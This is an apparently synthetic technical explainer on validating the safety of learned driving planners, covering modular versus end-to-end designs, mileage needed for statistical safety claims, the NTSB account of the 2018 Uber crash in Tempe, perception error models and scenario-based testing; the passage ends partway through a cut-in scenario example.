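# Safety validation of learned modular planning systems: simulation, scenario coverage and incident reports

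## What a learned planning system is, and what a safety claim about it says

A learned planning system is software that decides how a vehicle or robot moves, with at least some parts trained on data. Cars, drones, aircraft and legged robots use such systems, but most of the published safety evidence comes from automated driving. The software usually consists of several modules, each with its own task and a defined output that becomes the next module's input. The planner is the module that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. The automated driving system is all the hardware and software that drives the vehicle without a human driver.

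How much testing can reveal about a learned planning system depends partly on the system's design, which determines what testers can examine, and partly on the conclusion they hope to draw.

### One cycle of driving

A car is travelling at 30 mph towards a parked delivery van, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the van. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Perception identifies what is in these measurements, such as a stationary van 25 metres ahead, a lane edge, and a person half visible at the corner of the van. Localization works out where the car is and how fast it is moving. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, for instance that the pedestrian will keep walking into the lane. The planner chooses a path and a speed, which here might mean shifting slightly left and braking firmly, and control converts that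 plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats as the car slows and its view changes. At 30 mph, each extra tenth of a second in the cycle means the car travels about 1.3 metres further before it responds.

Researchers divide these systems into slightly different modules. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, treats prediction as a separate step, while Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, list localization but not prediction.

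Current vehicles almost always use a trained neural network for perception, because nobody knows how to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian in a camera image. Prediction and planning have since moved to trained networks too. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one trained network both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectories. Hand-written software is still most common in control, because conventional engineering works well for following a given path, though some designs use a trained network to turn observations directly into steering and braking commands.

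### Modular, end-to-end and mixed designs

In a classic modular system, engineers decide what passes from one module to the next, so testers can compare perception's list of objects with what was on the road, or give the planner a perfect list and see what it does. When the car behaves incorrectly, engineers can often trace the fault to one module, as Kapse points out. But a perception module typically reports only a box and a label for each object, and drops surrounding context that the planner might have needed. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light can lead the planner to choose a path into a busy junction. Modules that each pass their own tests can still fail in combination.

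An end-to-end system, in the strict sense, is a single trained network that maps sensor data to driving actions. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle that Kapse describes, which fed a 30-by-32 camera image and a coarser laser range image through 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction. If ALVINN drifted off the road, testers had no intermediate output labelled "road edge" to check. A tester of such a system can see its inputs and outputs but has to infer what happens between them.

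The term "end-to-end" has since become ambiguous. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in the December 2025 newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (Understanding AI), points out that it describes a way of training. Engineers can keep separate modules and still train them together by passing the error in the final driving decision back through all of them. Researchers call such designs "modular end-to-end". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the research systems UniAD and VAD as examples.

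Most designs that companies described in 2025 and 2026 are mixtures of this kind. Waymo's has a fast network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together) for unusual situations such as a burning car ahead. Both feed the network that predicts and plans. People can read some of the information that passes between these parts, such as objects and road layout. The rest consists of embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. A tester can check the readable part against the actual scene, but the planning network also uses the embeddings, so a correct object list does not prove that everything the planner received was correct.

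Waymo also runs a separate validation layer in the car, which checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. A tester can examine this layer alone by giving it bad trajectories and counting how many it stops. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer enforces hard limits from physics and traffic law but is itself AI-based, so it needs separate evidence. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz instead paired an end-to-end driving system with a parallel "classical" safety system (Kani, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*).

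The CLA is a driver-assistance car, as are Teslas running Tesla's FSD (Supervised) software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes how such systems do most of the driving in cities while a human supervises. A supervised car's crash record depends on both the driver and the software, and it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the software.

Companies disagree about how much structure a safe system needs. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single-network design is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, granted that explicit modules were easier to debug, but said Tesla gave them up because it found human values so hard to write as code. Understanding AI suspects that the designs differ less than either camp admits. Wayve, for example, a British company that advertises a single network,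 shows a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram and has published little about how the sub-system works. A tester therefore learns more from asking which intermediate outputs exist, whether they are readable, and whether the planner depends on them than from the label on a design.

### Scenarios, domains and loops

A scenario describes a road, its conditions and the movements of road users over a short time, as in the example of the van and the pedestrian. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track. For example, the car is travelling at 30 mph, and the pedestrian steps out at walking pace when the car is 20 metres away. If the car's speed can instead vary between 20 and 40 mph, and the pedestrian's pace between a stroll and a run, this is a scenario class.

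The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. A taxi service might limit itself to the mapped streets of one city with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and night, but never in snow. The van scenario is inside that domain on a dry street but outside it in a blizzard, where the test is whether the system detects that it should not be driving.

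In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded drive and proposes a plan at each moment, and the tester scores the plan, often by its distance from what the human driver did. The plan has no effect on the recording. Suppose the planner steers five centimetres too far to the right at each of ten steps. Every step starts again from the human driver's position, so the errors don't accumulate and each one looks harmless. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, in simulation or on a track, and its movement changes the planner's next input. Unless the planner corrects itself, the ten errors add up to half a metre, which may be enough to hit a cyclist at the kerb.

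Sources differ on what makes a test open-loop or closed-loop. Waymo calls a test open-loop if the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path whatever the car does, and gives the example of a vehicle that cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Lambertenghi and colleagues call a test closed-loop if the system's actions affect the vehicle's motion and its later observations. Their definition is more practical, provided the tester also states whether the other road users react. The choice of test matters because Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which offline and online tests gave different results about which inputs cause failures. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that researchers have been moving towards closed-loop benchmarks.

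### Four claims that tests can support

People run tests in order to claim something. The claims come in four kinds:

- a failure exists;
- version B is better than version A;
- the system passes a stated criterion;
- the system fails at no more than a given rate.

One run can establish that a failure exists. If the car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in a single concrete scenario, passing other scenarios does not change that result, and the tester does not need to know how often pedestrians do this. The tester does need to show that the scenario could happen and, if the run took place in a simulator, that the real car would fail too. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations the tester tried.

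Comparing two versions requires running both on the same scenarios and looking at where the results differ. Suppose version A fails 40 of 1,000 scenarios and version B fails 28. B may have fixed 18 failures and introduced 6 new ones. Whether B is better then depends on how serious those failures are and on exposure, which is how often each situation occurs in real operation. Six new failures at ordinary traffic lights could outweigh 18 fixes in situations that a car meets once in ten years. The comparison also doesn't establish how safe either version is, since both could be dangerous even if B is better.

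Claiming that a system passes a criterion requires a rule fixed before the test and a record that the testers followed it. The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP works this way. It named the CLA its best performer of 2025, based on a score that covers automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping support as well as crash protection. The result shows that the car did well in those tests. Any conclusion about other roads and situations needs a further argument that the tests represent them.

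A claim about a rate covers all the driving that the system will do. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) separates microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk to society. A thousand passes in hand-picked hard scenarios are evidence about microscopic risk, but deriving a rate from them also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. The direct evidence for a rate is a count of events over a known amount of driving that resembles the intended use.

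People easily confuse the last two kinds of claim, because standards turn one into the other. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking, asks developers to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and then a validation target, a concrete test result that shows the criterion is met. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example, an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions for human drivers. The developer then adjusts this figure with safety factors and uses a statistical model to convert it into a distance that test cars must complete. A team that completes the distance has passed a criterion, but it has supported a claim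 about the rate only if the test driving resembles real use and if events occur independently and at a constant average rate, as the model assumes.

A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, may draw on claims of all four kinds.

### How many miles a rate claim takes

The simplest rate claim starts from a clean record. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on F is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

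(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. After n miles without an event, the upper bound on F is therefore about 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result was about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars roughly 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

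The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since put the fatality rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published that November. This raises the requirement to about 294 million miles, because a lower human fatality rate takes more miles to match. However, first-half rates tend to be lower. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) shows 1.05 in each of the first two quarters of 2025 and 1.15 in each of the last two, so the full-year rate of 1.10 is the fairer benchmark.

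| US benchmark | Events per 100 million miles | Event-free miles needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| Deaths, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| Deaths, first half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million |

Fatality rates vary more by state than by year. In the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's estimated deaths per 100 million vehicle miles ranged from 0.38 in Alaska, which had only five deaths, to 1.60 in Mississippi. At those rates, the required mileage would be about 789 million miles in Alaska and 188 million in Mississippi. A developer should choose a benchmark that fits the operational design domain, which a national average may not do.

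All these figures are lower limits, since they assume that nothing goes wrong. A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate near 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. By their method, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer at all. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so claims about them can be tested in far fewer miles.

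Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, its successor, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, so one company can now accumulate roughly the distance such a proof requires. But Waymo accumulated those miles while carrying the public, so they could not have justified the decision to start carrying passengers.

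They also span many versions of the software, but the arithmetic assumes one unchanging F. Waymo describes a routine in which its tools flag poor driving, engineers train the system on better alternatives, and the company releases the improved version after testing. Retraining can alter a network's output in situations that nobody meant to change. Suppose version A drives 300 million miles without a death and version B then drives 5 million, also without one. The pooled record gives an upper bound just under 1 death per 100 million miles, while B's own record gives a bound of 60 per 100 million. If B were ten times as deadly as the average human driver, it would still have about a 60% chance of driving its 5 million miles without a death, and the pooled figure would hide the problem.

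The miles A drove count towards B to the extent that engineers can show B is no worse than A, which requires evidence comparing the two.

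## How modules fail together, and what tests of single modules show

The quickest way to compare two versions of the software is to test only the module that changed. Engineers can run a new perception network over recorded sensor data in a few hours and count the pedestrians it misses. That count indicates how the whole car will perform only if the other modules can handle the remaining errors. In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although its driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

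### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at roughly 45 mph when a woman pushing a bicycle started to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records.

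The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a system that predicted where a detected object would go from the object's class and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the system had already seen it. The system used the class to assign a likely goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was usually to continue along that lane. If perception changed the class, prediction discarded the history. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

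| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
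| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, and her successive positions led towards the car's lane. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded those positions. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to form, the system used an assumed goal to predict her path and placed that path along the neighbouring lane.

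The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because the system's false alarms would otherwise have caused hard, unnecessary braking. During that second, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. The design also ruled out full braking if it could only make a collision less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

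The late prediction mattered more than the pause. Within Uber's braking limits, a stop from 44.6 mph takes about 42 metres. The car was about 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop, and the one-second pause would not have begun. The prediction module did not place the woman in the car's lane until 1.3 seconds later. The pause dealt with false alarms in perception but made late recognition more dangerous.

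The Tempe crash was partly a failure within a single module, perception, and not only of how the modules worked together. Perception never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and the designers had not provided for people crossing outside crosswalks. A perception test that included such people might have exposed the problem, which had not been fixed despite about 50,000 trips by Uber's fleet along the same route. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

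Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through newer software that kept an object's history when its class changed and no longer paused before braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started to brake more than four seconds before impact. The newer version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much each fix contributed.

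### Errors that last, and delays

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses 20 given frames in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But the cause of a miss, such as glare or a dark coat, is often still there a tenth of a second later. If the chance of another miss after each miss is 0.9, the figure becomes

0.01 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014.

Both detectors miss 1% of frames, so a test that only counts missed frames gives them the same score. At ten frames a second, 20 consecutive missed frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. With a pedestrian constantly in view, the detector with persistent misses would lose the pedestrian for at least two seconds about five times an hour.

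Combining detections from several frames, a common remedy for missed detections, also does little when misses persist. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) models an emergency-braking system that accepts an obstacle only if the detector saw it in at least two of the last three frames. If misses are independent, such a filter cuts a 1% miss rate to about 0.03%. With the persistent misses above, it cuts the rate only to 0.99%. The paper's model therefore makes the chance of detection depend on recent detections, which correlate because the weather and the car's position change little between frames.

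Bad weather can keep error rates high for a long time. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes an experiment that approximated such weather by injecting errors into two detection modules at rates of 25% to 60% and recording the resulting errors in the module that locates objects. In some runs, the experimenters injected errors only during set intervals, as in intermittent snow.

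Filters also add delay, because a two-out-of-three filter cannot report a newly visible pedestrian until the detector has picked them up in two frames, at least one frame after the first detection. Prediction may then need several positions to estimate a speed, and the planner may wait before it brakes hard. Each delay can be acceptable when its module is tested alone, even if the total delay leaves the car too little time to stop.

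### Unfamiliar inputs and feedback

A learned planner responds reliably only to inputs that resemble its training data. If engineers train it on the true positions of road users, that data won't include the duplicate boxes and wrong speeds that a real detector produces. Training it on a detector's output helps, but the planner then adapts to that detector's errors. For example, it might learn to leave extra room because the detector places cars two metres too far away. A new detector that measures distance correctly would score better in its own test but change the planner's behaviour in ways that nobody had checked.

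Even a correct output can do harm if the next module lacks the information to interpret it. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simple rule that adjusted the planned path for traffic lights without working out which lanes they controlled. Because many of the visible lights did not apply to the car, the paths became less accurate and the collision rate over longer horizons rose.

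The car's motion also changes the input to perception. In the braking model of Cleaveland and colleagues, detection becomes more likely as the car approaches the obstacle. Being further away is usually safer, but they point out that in rare cases being slightly closer is better because perception is more accurate there. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) tested a model that uses the planned motion to predict errors in the estimated state. It reduced prediction error by 1.6% at a quarter of a second and by 12.6% at one second. In a separate evaluation, the average gain was only 2.3%, but it reached 5.5% at high speeds and large offsets. These gains are modest, but they mean that a planner that moves differently from human drivers may face different perception errors from those measured on recordings of human driving.

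### Perception error models

Engineers can study many of these effects without generating artificial camera images. A simulator already knows the true state of the scene, so they can replace perception with a perception error model, which is a probability distribution of perceived states given the true state:

P(perceived state | true state).

Each draw from the distribution is a list of objects containing errors, which the planner receives as if it came from a detector. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the perceived state as the true state plus an error, and focuses on random jumps, measurement noise and bias within fixed limits. Such models fill a gap, because simulation studies of driving policies usually assume ideal perception, as *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) points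 out.

A simple model of detector errors adds normally distributed noise to each object and deletes objects at a fixed rate. Real detectors also report objects that aren't there and give a whole row of parked cars the same wrong orientation, which such a model cannot reproduce. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to reproduce these patterns. Its inputs are the true objects, a map and, for each object, a random code that selects one of the many error patterns the detector might produce in that scene. They fitted it to three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second drives. On a measure of how well it matched each detector's precision, the network improved on the best earlier models by between 15% and 32%.

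They then tested a planner that had learned from human driving. For each scene they searched for codes that brought its planned path close to another road user, while each value stayed within one, two or three standard deviations of its mean. These are the results for a detector called BEVFormer:

| Planner's input | Scenes where the plan collides |
|---|---|
| Real detector output | 3.20% |
| Most likely errors from the model | 3.36% |
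| Worst errors found within 1 standard deviation | 4.47% |
| Worst errors found within 2 standard deviations | 5.27% |
| Worst errors found within 3 standard deviations | 6.20% |

The increase from 3.36% to 6.20% is a relative increase of 85%, the largest effect that Hanselmann and colleagues report. The increases for the other two detectors were 65% and 75%. The errors behind these collisions were similar in size to, or smaller than, those of DETR3D, one of the real detectors. They typically made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly, for example in stationary traffic.

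The 85% is a worst case and does not predict how often a car would crash. Without the search, the model's most likely errors gave almost the same collision rate as the real detector. The search limited each value separately to three standard deviations, and a combination of many extreme values can be very improbable, although the search did penalise unlikely codes. The test was open-loop, with three-second plans, so the planner could not recover when the next frame was better. The experiment still shows that plausible perception errors can cause this planner to fail. To estimate a failure rate, engineers also need the probability of each error, and they can account for it by using importance sampling with a perception error model.

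Several later tests of planners used simpler errors. *REINS* (2026) compared two planners in simulated highway traffic with random noise in the observed variables. At the highest noise level, the REINS planner's collision rate rose from 5.67% to 8.14%, and that of its strongest competitor, Plan-R1, rose from 12.83% to 19.87%. Dropping 5% of frames raised the original rates to 6.88% and 16.50%. The tests left out occlusion, map errors and cases where a tracker confuses one object with another, so they provide little evidence about a fault like the one in Tempe.

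*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) ran every scenario twice, once with hand-made errors in position, speed and lane offset and once without, so that a crash occurring only in the run with errors could be attributed to them. However, the hand-made errors may not resemble those of any real detector, and the experimenters did not intend their simple simulator to replace detailed validation.

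### Why a better module may not drive better

Module scores usually treat errors of the same size alike, but only some of them affect the planner. *Closing the Loop* (2025) combined several prediction models with several planners. The prediction model that ranked fifth in open-loop accuracy produced the best driving in closed-loop tests. With one of the planners, driving remained robust until the average prediction error reached 1.3 metres, and reducing the error further below that level did not reliably improve the driving.

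The same change in perception can also affect two planners differently. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared a detector that uses little compute with one that uses more in 1,440 recorded driving states. For the planner PDM-Closed, the choice of detector changed the safety score in 45 states. When the experimenters removed detections that matched no real object, the number fell to 6, so these false detections accounted for most of the effect. The collision part of the score changed in 24 states for PDM-Closed but in only one for IDM, a simple rule for following the vehicle ahead. A detector test that counted only missed objects would not have revealed most of the effect on PDM-Closed.

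*MoDitector* (2025) provides evidence that systems can tolerate considerable error. The researchers added random noise to the output of perception, prediction or planning at three levels. In prediction, for instance, they shifted path points by up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 metre. Only the highest level was effective at making the whole system fail. This is compatible with the EMPERROR result, because Hanselmann and colleagues searched for the pattern that misleads a planner, and random noise rarely forms that pattern.

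A very simple experiment shows how an average can hide the errors that matter. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a simulated agent had to work out which goal was active and avoid a hazard. Noise in the one variable that identified the goal caused the agent to enter the hazard in 35 of 240 runs, and the agent ran out of time in another 8. The total prediction error did not reflect these differences between runs. The task is very different from driving, but a detector that locates parked cars very accurately could likewise have a low average error while misjudging pedestrians at the kerb.

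Tracing a crash to the module that caused it is no easier. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that when a driving test fails, the software rarely stops at the point where the fault occurred. According to one study it covers, failures occur most often in the planner. Searches for failures have also found many planner faults. But the module that issued the bad command may have been responding appropriately to bad input.

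### Discrepancy propagation

*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to calculate an upper bound on a real system's failure probability when engineers cannot yet test the assembled system. The method uses only measurements of each real component on its own and a simulation of every component. The system fails if its final output, such as the distance by which a car leaves its lane, exceeds a threshold τ.

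The method needs a measure D of how far apart two distributions are. Reeb and colleagues mainly use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of points within each of two samples with the similarity of points across them. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Run the simulation and record every signal that passes between the simulated components.
2. Measure the distance between the simulation's inputs and a sample of real-world inputs. This is the first bound, B_in.
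3. Take the first component and its validation data, which are pairs of inputs and outputs measured on the real component. Give each pair v a weight α_v, and find the weights that solve

 B_out = max D(weighted real outputs, simulated outputs)

 subject to D(weighted real inputs, simulated inputs) ≤ B_in, with all α_v ≥ 0 and Σ α_v = 1.

4. Use B_out as the input bound for the next component, and repeat until the last one.
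5. Among all distributions of the final output that lie within the last bound of the simulated one, find the one with the largest share above τ. That share is F_max, the bound on the failure probability.

The optimisation in step 3 calculates how bad the real outputs could be, given what is known about the inputs. Suppose the component is a braking controller, and five of its 200 measured stops were on a slippery surface and far too long. The optimisation gives those five as much weight as the input bound permits, so the next component's calculation has to allow for more long stops than the simulation produced. Finding the exact maximum is hard, so Reeb and colleagues solve a relaxed version, which is practical for up to about 1,000 validation samples per component.

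They tested the method on eight benchmark systems, five of them with several components. They set the threshold so that the true failure probability was always 1%, so any bound below 1% was wrong. For comparison, they calculated a standard 95% confidence bound from the simulation alone. They also fitted a second statistical model to the component data and used its disagreement with the simulation as a safety margin. Each row of the table shows the share of wrong bounds in 40 runs.

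| Simulation | Discrepancy propagation | Simulation alone | Second model as margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate models, correct inputs | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inaccurate models, correct inputs | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Accurate models, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Inaccurate models, biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

These bounds are reliable but loose. For the systems with several components, the average bound on the failure rate was between about 8% and 36% when the inputs were correct, and between 13% and 90% when they were biased. A developer can learn almost nothing from a 90% bound. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are larger than safety-relevant applications normally require, and suggest using the method as a check before expensive road tests, or when a single component of an existing system changes.

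The guarantee also requires validation inputs that cover everything the component will receive in the real system. If nobody tested Uber's prediction module on an object whose class kept changing, no choice of weights could have put that case into the calculation. Signals must flow in one direction, from the first component to the last, and each must be a fixed set of values that doesn't change over time. Driving breaks the last two conditions, because the car's motion changes the next camera image and a run of missed frames matters more than any single missed frame. Reeb and colleagues suggest that summaries of whole time series could replace the static signals, but leave this and feedback loops to future research.

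### Setting a condition for each component

Engineers can also start from the safety target for the car and work out what each component must achieve. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, call a requirement on a component sufficient if meeting it guarantees the target, given what engineers know about the rest of the system. Their example is a car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects. It brakes as soon as perception estimates that an object is closer than a set distance. On each approach, perception makes k distance estimates while the car can still stop in time, so the car collides only if all k are too long.

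Nobody knows how strongly the k errors depend on each other. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which one miss means that all the others are misses too. The chance of missing every time can never exceed the chance of missing at the most favourable moment, which gives

expected collisions ≤ (lowest miss probability among the k moments) × (expected number of objects).

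If there is less than one object per 100 km and the lowest miss probability is under 0.001, the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km on average. For the detector with persistent misses, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the chance of 20 misses in a row. The true value was 0.0014, so the bound is conservative by a factor of about seven. Assuming independence gave 10⁻⁴⁰. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence only to show that a system is unsafe even under an optimistic assumption.

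The approach can greatly reduce the driving needed. They calculate that engineers would need about 16,000 perception samples and 26,500 km of data on how often objects appear to show, with 90% confidence, that there is fewer than one collision per million kilometres. A direct proof at the same confidence would take about 2.3 million km without a collision. If the true object rate and miss probability are each half the permitted value, each of the two data sets has an 80% chance of establishing its own limit. The proof needs both limits, so with independent data sets its chance of success is only about 64%. The reduction in driving also depends on a simple example in which the brakes always work, objects never move and unnecessary braking does no harm. A requirement for real traffic would also have to limit false alarms, which led Uber to delay its brakes.

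Discrepancy propagation can work with components that engineers do not understand, if they have enough measurements. Using sufficient conditions takes less data but more knowledge of how the system works. Neither method estimates how often failures in different modules coincide, but Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a model that does, described in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*.

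Their simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving fast and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often it changes state. Perception can temporarily overlook a hazard, and the driving policy (here, the planner and its safety monitors) can respond wrongly. When perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and the policy was otherwise perfect, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance was 1.2%. When both could fail, the result depended mostly on how often the policy failed after perception detected a hazard in time, because both rarely failed together.

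That ranking depends on the numbers Popov and colleagues chose. They could not measure several important rates, so they tried a range of values. The highest failure rate they tried for the policy after a late detection was 0.001, but in Tempe, after the system recognised the danger late, its own rules made it almost certain that it would not brake hard. The model can represent this kind of dependence between modules, but engineers have to know about the dependence before they can enter the right value.

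### When good modules make a good system

Good modules make a good system if each one meets a specification that the next module relies on. For example, in a car travelling at 30 mph, perception must report any pedestrian within half a second of their coming into view, with a position error of at most one metre. Planning and control must start braking within 0.3 seconds of that report, and brake at 7 m/s². The car travels 10.7 metres before it brakes and 12.8 metres while it stops. With one metre added for position error, it can stop for any stationary pedestrian who comes into view at least 25 metres ahead.

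This conclusion requires no test of the whole car, but engineers must test the planner on the worst reports that perception's guarantee allows, since true positions would be too easy. They must also check that perception meets its guarantee during hard braking and swerving, as well as on smooth recorded drives. The argument holds even though perception and the car's motion depend on each other, provided that all the guarantees hold at the start and that each module meets its guarantee in the next cycle whenever every module has met its own so far.

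Learned modules meet such guarantees only most of the time. If perception fails to meet its guarantee in one encounter in 100,000, and the planner fails to meet its own in two in 100,000, the system fails in at most three in 100,000. Adding the probabilities is valid even if the failures tend to coincide. Multiplying them would be valid only if either module could prevent the accident alone and their failures were independent. In the Tempe crash, the planner had no independent way to detect that the predicted path was wrong.

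A promise also needs an output with a defined meaning. Engineers can set a limit on the error in a pedestrian's estimated position, but they have no comparable limit for the numbers in an embedding. The error model by Hanselmann and colleagues so far covers only boxes around objects, and they name such internal signals as a future extension. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suspect that, for systems engineers cannot look inside, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for rare combinations of conditions.

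## Building a set of scenarios and measuring its coverage

Engineers cannot test a whole car in every situation, so they choose a set of scenarios and work out which situations it misses. They usually describe the conditions in which the system should work, define scenario classes, and draw concrete scenarios from each class. They then calculate coverage, the share of a defined space of situations that the tests have exercised. Coverage is an exact percentage, but it depends heavily on how the engineers defined the space.

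### One cut-in, from design domain to test

Suppose engineers are developing a system for motorways. They first describe its operational design domain by attributes. ISO 34503, the international standard for such descriptions, groups attributes into scenery (such as road type and number of lanes), environmental conditions (such as rain and daylight) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the car's own speed). The engineers might choose motorways with at least two lanes in each direction, wet or dry, by day or night, at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second (72 to 108 km/h).

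The next step is to define scenario classes, such as the cut-in, in which the car stays in its lane while another vehicle changes lane and ends up directly ahead. StreetWise, a method from the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines each class by a set of tags, as de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. The tags form trees. "Changing lane", for instance, branches into "left" and "right", so engineers can treat all cut-ins as one class or separate them by direction.

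The class also needs parameters, which for the cut-in could be the car's speed, the gap when the other vehicle enters the lane, the closing speed (the car's speed minus the other vehicle's) and the duration of the lane change. Engineers give each parameter a range and a distribution, ideally fitted to recorded cut-ins, and draw one value of each to get a concrete scenario. In the three draws below, the car reacts after half a second and the other vehicle keeps a constant speed.

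| Gap | Closing speed | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 m/s | 1.4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 0.2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s² |

A short gap combined with a high closing speed requires braking at about the limit of good tyres on a dry road and well beyond their limit on a wet one, although neither condition is difficult by itself.

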